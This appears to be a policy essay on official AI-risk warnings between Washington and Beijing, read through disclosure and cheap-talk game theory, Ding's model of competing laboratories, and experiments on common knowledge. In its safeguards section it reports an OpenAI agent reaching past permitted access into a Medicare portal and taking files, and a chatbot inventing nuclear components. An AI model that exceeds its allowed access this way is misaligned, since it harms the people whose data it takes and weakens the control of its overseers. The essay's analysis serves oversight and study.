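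In a November 30 report, researchers in Finland and China credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 flaws, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). There's no sign that these are the weaknesses the Americans found, but a Chinese team with a strong model might find those too, especially now that it knows there is something to look for.

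Soghoian asks whether the NSA, which claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, knew of the weaknesses before the AI companies did. Only people with access to classified information can say. The same uncertainty applies to China's agencies. If they had found the weaknesses years ago, they would have learned nothing new about the mathematics from an American warning.

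The warning would, however, have told Beijing that the Americans now knew. Beijing could not have worked this out from mathematics, because it is a fact about the sender. It would matter because China's secret messages might be at risk. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, and an American agency could do the same with Chinese traffic.

### Failed safeguards and near misses

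A safeguard failure that causes no visible harm is among the hardest things for an outsider to detect. Before the OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. That attempt became public as part of the account of the later break-in. If the agent had given up after the first failure, no files would have been stolen, and perhaps no one would have emailed Canberra.

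In a similar case, CNN reported that American forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship because of a chatbot's mistake. If the account is accurate, China might have noticed the aircraft that took off, but it could not have seen that an AI system had made up the nuclear components or that a senior analyst had caught the error. The explanation became public because four people talked to a news organization.

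Testing a public model won't reveal such problems either. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which are supposed to comply with any request. These versions may also have permission to read private code, change experimental code or start training runs. The agent that entered the Medicare portal lacked a public model's usual safeguards, so a Chinese institute that spent a month studying OpenAI's filters from outside would have learned nothing about that agent.

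OpenAI did not record the breach for 54 days, which suggests that even the developer can miss a failure. A spy inside the company during that time might have found no report to steal.

### Intentions are harder to discover than abilities

Some intentions are public. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. A rival can read these plans on a website and later check whether the companies carried them out.

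The US government's intentions were much less clear that same week. Reuters's sources said the NSA was considering rules that would require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, and would give the agency a first look at any significant findings. Reuters couldn't determine whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. The NSA then responded to the reports of a pause.

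A Chinese analyst could read these reports in at least two ways. The NSA may have wanted to stop dangerous attacks from spreading while everyone moved to safer encryption, or to keep the attacks for its own use. A listening device in a meeting room could provide evidence for one reading, but officials may have had both aims or may not have decided yet. Spies could also steal a draft policy, but the final version might differ.

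A warning can contain something that didn't exist before it. If a government uses one to promise to hold a model back for three months, no spy could have reported that promise a week earlier. The rival would still have to decide whether to rely on it.

Even governments that want to reassure people can confuse them. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which seemingly mixed messages made it hard for cybersecurity experts to judge the threat. The companies and the administration then coordinated their statements of December 5. If American experts reading in their own language had trouble telling how worried officials were, foreign analysts probably did too.

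### Does the sending government know?

A government can pass on only what it has learned, and much of what happens inside an AI company never reaches the government. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work at the plants and see monitoring data as it comes in. Drug companies must also submit plans for their trials before the trials begin. AI companies face few such duties before a release.

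The main laws do cover some internal use, as Kwon and Casper found when they reviewed them in January 2026.

| Rules | Internal use | Incident reports | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Covered if "extensive", a term the law leaves undefined | Within 15 days | No register of the companies covered and no independent check |
| New York's RAISE Act | Covered, with the same undefined term | Within 72 hours | Companies register, but not their internal models; no independent check |
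| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Apparently covered when a company puts a system into service for its own use | Required for serious incidents throughout a model's life | Detailed model reports only when a model goes on the market |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require companies to file quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. If a model crossed a dangerous threshold the day after a company filed, the next summary could be three months away. The summaries don't have to include the underlying test data, so a government that wanted to attach test logs to a warning would have to ask for them separately.

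The laws are also written as if a model stays roughly the same between reports. Public models have numbered versions because customers want stability, but engineers can retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools at any time. SB 53 leaves unclear which changes would require an update before the next quarter. In the EU, a company must reassess a model in the highest category, systemic risk, after a "material" change, but the company largely decides what counts as material.

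A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let federal officials demand code, data and even model weights. But they would have to know which companies to investigate, and they would have no reason to look into a system used only inside a company. The bill would also be enforced only after a company released a system to outsiders.

According to Matishak and Martin, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum encryption, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. These deadlines would help protect the government against attacks like the hidden one, but they don't require an AI company to tell anyone what its unreleased models can do.

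Reporting deadlines would have made only a modest difference in the Medicare case. If a 15-day limit had run from August 12, the latest date by which OpenAI had recorded the breach, the company would have had to report it by August 27, two weeks before it emailed Australia. A 72-hour limit would have required a report almost four weeks before the email. Neither limit could have shortened the time OpenAI took to notice the breach. A report under California law would also have gone to California's authorities, who would have had to inform Washington before it could warn another country.

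The discoveries about encryption suggest a more hopeful conclusion. The companies say they told the US government promptly, then consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field. Washington probably learns fastest about discoveries that affect its own intelligence agencies, because the companies know whom to call and why it matters. They have no such obvious contact for an embarrassing alignment test or a small breach of someone else's server.

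Knowledge can also stay within one part of a government. NIST, which sets the civilian standards for encryption, issued a short statement on December 3. Soghoian noted that the statement named no algorithms and didn't seem to address the private disclosures. NIST may not have known the details, or may have known them and kept quiet. An office that staffed a hotline to Beijing could be in either position.

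The Chinese government may hear about its companies' models sooner, given the close ties Arnold described, but outsiders know little about how such reports reach it. A Chinese company could also discover its own incident two months late, as OpenAI did.

### Six kinds of fact and how else a rival might learn them

Each delay below starts when the company learns the fact. The delays apply to a closed American model and a rival without a spy on the right team. Such a spy could cut most of these delays to days.

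| Kind of fact | Most likely other source | Likely delay without a warning (author's assessment) |
|---|---|---|
| That a model exists | Company announcements, press leaks, former employees | Weeks to a few months |
| What it can do | Public test reports and the rival's own tests after release | One to six months; longer if the company never releases it |
| How it was built | Former employees, papers and technical details of later models | Six months to several years, and usually incomplete |
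| The evidence of hazard | Published summaries of tests, or signs of an attack on the rival's own network | Weeks to months for a summary; perhaps never for the full logs |
| The state of its safeguards | Press leaks, investigations after an incident, tests of the public version | One to four months after a serious failure; perhaps never after a near miss |
| What the sender intends | Public statements and later behavior | Days for an announced plan; otherwise, until the sender acts |

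## Would a rival believe a warning, and what would it infer from silence?

A government has to decide how much to believe a rival's warning and what to infer from months without one. The earlier worked example avoided both problems by assuming a fully reliable channel, in which the sender reported every crossing and never invented one. A real government would sometimes have reasons to conceal a crossing or to invent one.

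### When talk is cheap

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender loses nothing by sending it and the recipient can't check it. The warning "A company here has a model that can break into defended networks" is cheap talk if it comes without evidence. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a sender who wants something different from the recipient reports only a range in which the truth lies. The messages can be more detailed when their interests are closer.

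Suppose experts rate a new model's danger from 0 to 100, with every rating equally likely. The rival wants to respond to the true rating, but the sender wants it to respond as though the rating were 10 points higher. If the rival took exact ratings at face value, the sender would add 10 points to every rating. The rival would expect this, so exact ratings would no longer be informative.

Vaguer messages can still be credible. In the version of the model that Wolitzky (2024) presents in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the sender's bias, which is 40 points here. Only two messages are then possible, "below 30" and "above 30". The rival would respond to the first as if the rating were 15 and to the second as if it were 65. A sender whose model rates exactly 30 would like a response of 40, which is 25 points from both, so it has no preference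 between them. Senders below 30 prefer the first response and senders above 30 prefer the second, so none of them gains by lying.

With a bias of 5 points, the sender could use three credible messages (0–13, 13–47 and 47–100). With a bias of 25 points or more, it would have none. The ranges get wider toward the top, so a sender known to exaggerate can be fairly precise about small dangers but only vague about large ones. The reverse is true of a sender known to play dangers down.

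Wolitzky points out that cheap talk can always fail completely. If the recipient ignores every message, the sender may as well write anything, which makes the recipient right to ignore it. This is the only possible outcome when the two sides' interests are exactly opposed. Soviet officials, for instance, disbelieved the United States when it renounced biological weapons in 1969.

A biased sender may still be believable about comparisons. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and a customer who will buy at most one. The seller wants to sell either one, so the customer can't trust praise for either good, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. Telling the customer which is better raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a government that wanted its rival to spend heavily on defense, whatever the danger, might still say truthfully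 whether power grids or banks were more exposed. But Wolitzky doubts that such results are robust, because even a slight preference for selling one of the goods could determine what the seller says.

### Reasons to exaggerate, play down or wait

A government might exaggerate a danger to persuade its rival to slow down, deter an attack or strengthen its position in talks. It may also unknowingly repeat a company's exaggeration. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive calling Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing".

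Other motives lead a sender to understate the danger. A state that expects sabotage of any project that gets too far ahead would want its best model to look ordinary. After an incident, officials may want to avoid blame. If a model has found a flaw in widely used software, the sender's spies may want the rival to leave it unpatched.

A sender can also choose when to give a truthful warning. It could repair its own networks first and warn the rival a month later. It could also wait until just before a model's release, when the warning would reveal almost nothing but still earn some goodwill. The US-China announcements set no deadline that would prevent such delays.

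Some of these motives lead the sender to boast and others to hide something, so a rival that doesn't know which the sender is doing can't tell which way to correct. If it knew the sender always added 10 points, it could allow for that, at least roughly.

Official messages are rarely pure cheap talk, because a government caught lying is less likely to be believed next time. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and messages that cannot be false at the other. A rival's spies can move a channel away from cheap talk, because the sender has more to lose by sending a false warning if the spies have a fair chance of discovering it.

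### If the sender can show evidence

At the far end of the continuum, the sender can withhold information but can't lie. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the consequences with a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may label it, but any label must be true. A customer who sees "at least six apples" concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". By the same reasoning, the customer concludes that an unlabeled box is empty.

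The reasoning is called unravelling, because silence falls apart step by step. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a Stanford lecture, uses students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0:

1. At first only students above 3.8 show their grades. An employer assumes that the silent ones average 2.9.
2. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 now look worse than they are, so they show their grades too. The silent ones now average 2.45.
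3. Students above 2.45 do the same, and so on until only the very worst student has no reason to speak.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, found the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The buyer, with "extreme skepticism", assumes that anything the salesman leaves out is unfavorable, so the salesman reveals everything that matters to the purchase. By the same reasoning, a government whose companies guard their AI models well would publish the audits, and a rival would assume the worst about a government that published none.

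The argument needs evidence that the recipient can check, and only some of the facts in a warning come with it. A software flaw is the easiest to verify because the recipient can try the attack on its own copy of the program. Test logs are weaker evidence because the sender could edit them. A sender can hardly prove that nobody ordered an attack, so the recipient has little more than the sender's word about intent, even when the rest of the message is well supported.

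### Why silence isn't always an admission

Unravelling stops early if disclosure has a cost, such as the work of checking the evidence or the secrets it gives away. Take a security audit scored from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and let publishing it cost the sender the equivalent of 10 points. In the standard model, which Smith traces to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983), the score T at which a sender is indifferent solves this equation:

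T − c = average of all scores below T

If disclosure reduces the sender's payoff by 10 (c = 10), senders with scores below a threshold of 20 stay silent, and a rival correctly takes silence to mean a score of about 10. Doubling c doubles the threshold. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) also reports Verrecchia's result that more precise evidence lowers the threshold, because withholding it does the sender more harm.

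Silence is also ambiguous when the sender may have nothing to disclose. A sender with no audit can't prove that it has none, so a sender with a bad audit can stay silent and be mistaken for one without an audit. Smith attributes this mechanism to Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If a quarter of senders have no audit, audited senders with scores below 33 stay silent, and the rival can infer only that a silent sender's score averages 33. If every sender had an audit, the rival would infer a score of zero from silence.

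This second problem is severe for AI. OpenAI apparently overlooked the Medicare breach for weeks, and officials often know less than the companies do. A rival that hears nothing can't tell whether the other government is hiding a crossing, doesn't know about one, or has none to report.

A sender may also be unsure what its audience will consider good news. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) discusses firms that don't know their audience's preferences. Unravelling starts with the sender whose news is most favorable, and with dangerous capabilities it's unclear who that is. A test showing that a model is excellent at hacking might make Beijing more respectful or more inclined to sabotage. If American officials can't predict which, they may prefer to keep quiet even if they have the strongest model.

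People are also less suspicious of silence than the theory assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), 324 people played a disclosure game for 45 rounds. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could report it truthfully or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for accuracy, and the first player earned more when the guess was higher.

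Senders reported more than 90% of the fours and fives, but only 44.5% of the twos and 11% of the ones. In theory, they should have reported every two, and receivers should have answered silence with a guess of 1. When senders stayed silent, receivers who got no feedback guessed about 2.3 on average. In a version with ten numbers, receivers guessed 3.4, while the hidden numbers averaged 2.6. Senders expected receivers to guess too high, and withholding low numbers paid off.

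Receivers did better when they learned the true number after every round; their average guess was then 1.9. Governments would seldom get such feedback, because they might receive only a few AI warnings in a decade and learn years later, or never, what the other side had held back. Intelligence analysts are probably more suspicious than the mostly undergraduate players, but too much suspicion would also distort their estimates.

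### A duty to notify changes what silence means

Governments could make silence more informative by agreeing on a standing duty to report every crossing of a defined threshold. The rival in the earlier example puts the probability of a crossing at 30%, and we leave out its spies for now. If the sender obeys the duty in 90% of crossings, a period of silence lowers that probability to 4%. If reporting is voluntary and the sender reports 20% of crossings, silence lowers it only to 26%.

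The duty to warn produces 4.5 times as many warnings as a voluntary channel, but about six times as much information (0.70 bits against 0.11), because the rival also learns something from silence. A voluntary warning can still surprise the rival, but silence on a voluntary channel can't reassure it much.

A duty works this well only if the rival expects the sender to obey it. No court could punish Washington or Beijing for failing to report, so the main penalty would come from being found out. A government that thought the other side's spies had a good chance of discovering an unreported crossing would have more reason to report it. Regular statements that there was nothing to report would add to the pressure, because a government that hid a crossing would then have to lie outright.

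A government that fully obeyed a duty to report dangerous test results still couldn't report dangers it hadn't discovered. The duty may also discourage testing. Jin and colleagues cite a 1985 theory by Matthews and Postlewaite in which sellers avoid collecting data on quality so that nobody can demand it later. Similarly, a government that had to report every dangerous result might run fewer tests on the models that worried it most.

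The channel that Washington and Beijing have announced does not require either side to warn the other about AI capabilities, so if neither sends such a warning next year, each will learn almost nothing from the other's silence.

### Ding's model of a warning between competitors

A fully believable warning may still reveal to a rival something the sender wanted to hide. Ding, an economist at Renmin University of China, studies this problem in a model with two competing AI laboratories.

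Laboratory A knows whether its research is advanced (H) or less advanced (L). It tests its system and may find verifiable evidence of a hazard. If it does, it can publish a warning or stay silent. The warning proves that the hazard is real but contains nothing about A's progress. Defenders use it to protect vulnerable software.

Laboratory B, the competitor, sees only whether a warning has appeared. It then keeps to its planned pace or accelerates, for example by bringing forward a training run. The warning gives B a reason to hold back, because the hazard makes rushing more dangerous. But advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so the warning also suggests that Laboratory A is ahead, and B gains more by trying to catch up.

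The model uses these symbols:

- **q** is the share of hazards that occur at advanced laboratories.
- **u** is the cutoff for B, which accelerates after a warning if it thinks A is advanced with a probability above u.
- **b** is A's benefit from warning, including protection from an accident that would hurt A too.
- **K_L** and **K_H** are A's losses if B accelerates. K_H is larger because an advanced laboratory has a lead to lose.
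- **C** is the highest possible cost of preparing a warning. Costs are spread evenly between 0 and C.
- **x** is the probability that B accelerates after a warning.

A laboratory warns if its cost is below its benefit minus its expected loss. The shares of hazards that the two types report are therefore:

z_L = (b − K_L x) / C and z_H = (b − K_H x) / C

The table shows what would happen at three values of x when q = 0.6, u = 0.5, K_L = 1, K_H = 2, b = 2 and C = 5.

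| If B accelerates after | Advanced laboratories report | Others report | B's belief that a laboratory that warns is advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 40% | 40% | 0.6 |
| Half of warnings | 20% | 30% | 0.5 |
| All warnings | 0% | 20% | 0 |

The first row can't last, because a belief of 0.6 is above B's cutoff and B would start to accelerate. The last can't last either. Only less advanced laboratories would still be reporting, and B would have no reason to chase them. In the middle row B's belief equals its cutoff, so it is indifferent and can accelerate half the time. Ding gives a general formula for this balance, x = b / b†, where:

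b† = K_H + (1 − q) u (K_H − K_L) / (q − u)

Here b† is 4, so x = 0.5. B always accelerates after a warning if b exceeds b†, and never does if q is no higher than u.

Advanced laboratories withhold more because they have more to lose, and B allows for this. A voluntary warning is therefore weaker evidence of progress than a compulsory report of a randomly chosen hazard would be, though it is equally good evidence of danger. The voluntary warning leaves B's estimate of progress at 0.5, while the compulsory report would leave it at 0.6. B would always accelerate after a compulsory report, because 0.6 is above its cutoff.

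Compulsory reporting would also make silence more revealing. In Ding's numerical illustration, 20% of evaluations find a hazard, and 10% of laboratories without one are advanced. With those figures added to this example, B initially sees a 20% chance that A is advanced. Silence lowers this to 18.5% if reporting is voluntary and to 10% if it is compulsory.

When the benefit of warning is no larger than K_L, the model has a second possible outcome in which nobody warns because every laboratory fears that B would take any warning as proof of an advanced project. Ding argues that this outcome is fragile because less advanced laboratories would gain from warning under a wider range of responses by B than advanced ones would, so B should suspect that a surprise warning came from a less advanced laboratory.

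### Rewards for warning and private reports

A government might want to pay laboratories to report hazards. Suppose a subsidy raises b from 2 to 2.8 in the example. Advanced laboratories then report 28% of hazards and other laboratories report 42%, so the number of warnings rises by 40%. But B accelerates after 70% of warnings instead of 50%, so the share of all hazards that lead to acceleration nearly doubles, from 12% to 23.5%.

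B's belief after a warning stays at 0.5 throughout. The subsidy draws in more advanced laboratories, which would raise the belief, but B responds by accelerating more often, which deters some of them. An official who checked only the published warnings would see the same mix of laboratories as before and could miss the extra competition. The belief stays exactly constant only if B has a single known cutoff. If competitors differ in how burdensome they find accelerating, the belief rises a little.

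Ding's other remedy is a confidential channel to defenders that B can't observe. Suppose a private report is worth 1.8 to the laboratory instead of 2, because it reaches fewer defenders. Less advanced laboratories still warn in public, while advanced ones use both routes.

| | Public warnings only | With a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards that advanced laboratories report | 20% | 36% |
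| Hazards that others report | 30% | 38% |
| How often B accelerates after a public warning | 50% | 10% |
| B's belief after a public warning | 0.5 | 0.5 |

B accelerates much less because advanced laboratories can now report privately instead. If B accelerated at any higher rate, they would all switch to private reports, and B would have no laboratories left worth trying to catch up with. If a private report were worth less than 1, no laboratory would make one.

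A warning to a rival government can't be confidential in this sense, because the rival receives it. The remedy works in other cases, such as the encryption weaknesses that American companies reported privately to Washington. It might partly work for a message between ministries if the receiving ministry kept the message from its country's companies, but the sender would have to trust the ministry to do so.

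Ding also asks whether warnings make accidents less likely overall. Voluntary warnings do if the laboratory's only reward is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. The laboratory pays for the warning and suffers when B accelerates, so it warns only if the protection outweighs the added danger. Warnings may not reduce the overall risk if a subsidy pays for them, or if B's haste endangers people whose losses the laboratory ignores.

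In the paper's illustration, each warning cuts the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points and each acceleration adds 4, so warnings help as long as B accelerates after fewer than three quarters of them. With no subsidy, warnings lower the overall accident risk by 0.02 percentage points. The best subsidy nearly doubles that reduction, but with a very large one, warnings raise the risk by 0.08 points. These effects are small because hazards are uncommon and laboratories leave many unreported.

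### How well does the model fit governments?

The model concerns companies, and a government's benefits and losses would differ. If a rival accelerates, a state might lose military security as well as sales, which would raise both K_L and K_H. The benefit b could be smaller, since a government that spies on its rival may not want the rival's networks repaired. It could also be larger if both governments fear the same catastrophe.

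A government is also less likely than Laboratory A to know how advanced its own side is, because officials may know only what a company has told them. If they warn without knowing, they might warn about advanced and less advanced projects at similar rates, and the rival would have less reason to discount what a warning implies about progress.

In Ding's model, a warning proves that a hazard exists and reveals nothing else. But as the paper acknowledges, Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview included summaries of benchmark results, so competitors could read about the system's abilities. A warning that an AI system had broken into a defended network unaided would also reveal its abilities, because the ability is itself the hazard. Ding's model fits better when a warning describes a particular software flaw and leaves out how the AI system found it.

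The results also depend on B still being able to overcome A's lead. If A were too far ahead to catch, evidence of its progress would discourage B. Advanced laboratories would then have a reason to advertise their progress, and B should draw the opposite inference from silence.

There is little direct evidence that warnings make competitors accelerate. Ding notes that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. OpenAI says it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. Competitors evidently react to news of progress, but that news was a rumor about mathematics.

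### What if the rival already knows how advanced the sender is?

In Ding's model, a warning is B's only clue to A's progress, because B has no spies, benchmarks or former employees to consult. The redundancy claim concerns a rival with many clues. The two cases below extend the model and do not appear in the paper. They keep the same values of u, b, K_L, K_H and C.

In the first case, B knows A's progress for certain. B accelerates if A is advanced and keeps to its planned pace if A isn't, whether or not a warning arrives. Warnings can no longer provoke B into accelerating, so A has no competitive reason to stay silent. Both types of laboratory report 40% of hazards, up from an average of 24%. B learns nothing about A's progress from the warnings, but it hears about more hazards than before.

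In the next case, B's spies give it only a strong suspicion that a hazard comes from an advanced laboratory, raising its estimate of the probability from 0.6 to 0.75. A knows this, and B would still keep to its planned pace if it received no warning. Advanced laboratories then report only 8% of hazards, because B accelerates after 80% of warnings.

| What B knows beforehand | Advanced laboratories report | Others report | Effect of a warning on B's pace |
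|---|---|---|---|
| Only how common advanced laboratories are | 20% | 30% | Accelerates after 50% of warnings |
| Has a strong suspicion (0.75) | 8% | 24% | Accelerates after 80% of warnings |
| Knows for certain | 40% | 40% | None |

As a rival's intelligence improves, an advanced sender can therefore become less open before it becomes more open. The sender has the strongest reason to keep quiet when the rival already suspects its lead, because the rival then needs only a little more evidence to act. Once the rival is certain, the sender has no lead left to hide and can warn more freely.

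The sender has to guess which row applies. An American official who wrongly believed that Beijing already knew how advanced a company was might approve a warning as harmless and give away the lead that silence would have protected.

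## Does official word matter when the fact is already known?

If that official is right and Beijing already knows everything in the warning, its contents give Beijing no new information and no lead time. But sending it still changes what each government knows about what the other knows, and some joint actions they might want to take depend on that.

### Knowing, and knowing that the other side knows

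Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese ministry's server during a test. Chinese analysts find the traces and work out where the agent came from, but nobody in Washington has heard about it, so Beijing's knowledge is private. A week later the company tells US officials. Both governments now know, but neither can be sure that the other does, which is one form of shared knowledge. If Washington then tells Beijing and the two discuss the break-in face to face, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that each knows that the other knows, knows that the other knows that it knows, and so on without end.

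Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, gives an everyday example of the endless chain. Two co-workers are riding home on a packed bus, separated by the crowd, when a friend on the sidewalk invites them both for a drink. Each wants to get off only if the other does. If one hears the friend but can't tell whether his colleague did, he stays on. If he sees her look up but doubts that she has seen him, he may still stay on, because she may think he missed the invitation.

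Chwe argues that ceremonies, rallies and big broadcasts solve this problem because everyone in the audience can tell that everyone else is getting the same message. He cites television advertising as evidence. Companies whose products are more appealing when many others buy them tend to advertise on the most popular shows, and they pay more per viewer to do so.

Two governments are like the passengers if each would stop a dangerous kind of AI test only if the other stopped too.

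### The electronic mail game

In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) showed that two players can know a lot about each other's knowledge and still fail to act together. In the version below, the players are two governments. The probabilities come from *Rubinstein's Proof* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the other numbers are invented.

A certain kind of AI test has a 49% chance of being dangerous, and only Government A finds out whether it is. If it is dangerous, each government gains 2 when both pause. A government that pauses alone loses 3, and one that keeps testing gets 0. If the tests are safe, continuing them is always better.

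When A discovers a danger, its computer automatically sends B a warning. B's computer automatically confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Each government sees only how many messages its own computer has sent.

1. If A finds that the tests are safe, it carries on.
2. If B receives nothing, either the tests are safe (51%) or they are dangerous and the warning got lost (about 0.5%). B is 99% sure that they are safe, so it carries on.
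3. If A sends a warning and gets no confirmation, either the warning or the confirmation got lost. The chance that it was the warning is 50.25%, and in that case B is carrying on. Even if B would pause in the other case, pausing would bring A an average of 0.4975 × 2 − 0.5025 × 3 = −0.51. A carries on.
4. If B confirms the warning and hears nothing more, either A never got the confirmation, and is carrying on as in step 3, or A's next message got lost. The odds are the same as before, so B carries on too, although both governments know about the danger.
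5. The same reasoning applies to every later message.

On average, 99 messages get through before one goes missing, and neither government ever pauses.

Real officials would be unlikely to behave like this after 50 confirmations, and Rubinstein himself called the example paradoxical. According to *Faulty Communication*, the result still holds with more realistic timing and more than two players, but it depends on how much a government loses by pausing alone. If that loss were 1 instead of 3, pausing after an unconfirmed warning would bring A an average gain of 0.49, provided B pauses whenever it gets a warning. Two governments should therefore find it easier to start a short pause that either can reverse with little loss.

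They could also limit the number of messages. Suppose they agree in advance that a pause begins after one warning and one reply. B then pauses when it replies, and A pauses when the reply arrives. B accepts a 1% risk that the reply gets lost and it pauses alone, so its average gain is 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 3 = 1.95. In Rubinstein's game, the endless confirmations prevent the pause even though they seem to make the exchange safer, so a hotline's rules should specify which message is the last.

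### What people do in experiments

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, tested whether people treat common knowledge differently from shared knowledge. They ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes one setup in which participants played bakers. A baker could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit or hot dog buns for a larger one, but the buns paid off only if the butcher made hot dogs. The butcher would make them only if the day's price was high enough. Participants learned the price either from a messenger, who also told them varying amounts about what the butcher knew, or from a public loudspeaker.

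Peters and colleagues repeated the test in 2019 with 247 participants. The original study's figures are rounded, as Thomas gave them in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015).

| What the player knows | Chose to cooperate, 2014 | Chose to cooperate, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions are good | About 15% | 39% |
| The partner knows this too | About 50% | 43% |
| The partner also knows that the player knows | About 50% | 55% |
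| Everyone heard it over the loudspeaker | About 85% | 70% |

The order was the same in the replication, but the gap between private and common knowledge shrank from about 70 points to 31. Peters and colleagues excluded 345 people, more than they kept, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Many players took the risk with private knowledge alone, and some refused it even with the loudspeaker. Common knowledge makes joint action more likely, but people don't treat it as the strict requirement it is in Rubinstein's game.

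People also don't seem to work through the endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, asked participants about characters who had learned of an event such as a car crash. When two characters had watched the event together, participants' confidence in what each believed about the other's beliefs was still 72.5% six layers deep. Participants apparently treated the event as openly "out there".

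When one character knew about the other only through a private tip, participants still wrongly judged beliefs of any depth to be justified 23% of the time. An official who has read secret reports about a rival's model for months could make a similar mistake and assume that both sides openly understand something neither has ever mentioned.

Some scholars doubt that common knowledge explains much social behavior. *Uncommon Knowledge*, an Oxford dissertation, argues at length against its importance. The experiments support a weaker claim, that people are more willing to take a joint risk after a public announcement than after a private message with the same facts. The case for official warnings can rest on that claim.

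### Why can't a government cite its spies?

Suppose a Chinese spy reports that an unreleased American model can break into defended networks. If Chinese diplomats propose joint limits on that model, the Americans will ask how they know it exists. If only a dozen people saw the test results, investigators will have a short list of suspects. Beijing may prefer to say nothing, in which case the talks never start. An official warning removes this obstacle, because Chinese diplomats can quote it without revealing that they already knew.

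Governments have faced the same problem over nuclear weapons. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to reveal another state's violations but hold back to protect their sources and methods. In *Nuclear Proliferation* (2020), they found that governments gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, more intelligence when it got better at protecting secrets. The number of suspected nuclear facilities also fell, but the arrangement gave the states with the best intelligence subtle influence over the agency. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, also considers such sharing risky for both sides but critical to verifying arms control.

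A government can sometimes show evidence that is safe to reveal. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy let his ambassador confront the Soviets at the United Nations with photographs from U-2 spy planes. An article in War on the Rocks recounts that the world learned only later that the Americans and British also had a source in Soviet military intelligence, Oleg Penkovsky. Satellite images of a data center could serve the same purpose in talks about computing power, though not in talks about a dangerous test result.

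A warning can also give the recipient cover for acting on what it already knew. If Chinese ministries suddenly fixed the exact software flaws that an unreleased American model had found, Washington might suspect a spy. After an official warning about those flaws, the same repairs would look normal.

An official warning can also be shared more widely than a spy's report. An intelligence agency may be able to show its report to 50 cleared officials, but sending it to thousands of hospitals, banks and power companies would risk exposing the source. A ministry could pass an official warning on to them if the sender allowed it.

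### What acknowledgement costs

States have often known about each other's secret activities and kept quiet. In late 1951 and early 1952, US intelligence concluded that Soviet pilots were fighting American and allied aircraft over North Korea every day. The CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were physically involved in the war. Moscow had good reason to expect the Americans to notice. Yet Washington kept the secret for about half a century (Winter-Levy 2019, *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, a review of Austin Carson's book *Secret Wars*).

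Carson argues that both governments kept quiet because they wanted to keep the war limited. If Washington had announced that Russians were shooting down Americans, hawkish politicians and voters might have forced it to hit back. In *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), he calls this "tacit collusion". The two sides cooperated to hide the fighting without having to negotiate, so unspoken knowledge can sometimes be enough for joint restraint. It helped that each side could see what the other did in the air, whereas a government usually can't see whether a foreign company has stopped running a test.

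Other countries may also react to an official disclosure. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson examined how the United States handled what it knew about 13 secret nuclear weapons programs. It hid its knowledge in five cases: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq before 1990. In those cases, American officials thought they were unlikely to stop the program and feared that several other states would seek nuclear weapons in response. In the other eight, where at least one of these conditions was missing, the United States disclosed what it knew. All 13 cases fit their theory, though Carnegie and Carson had to infer officials' beliefs from documents, and they say Pakistan has more than one explanation.

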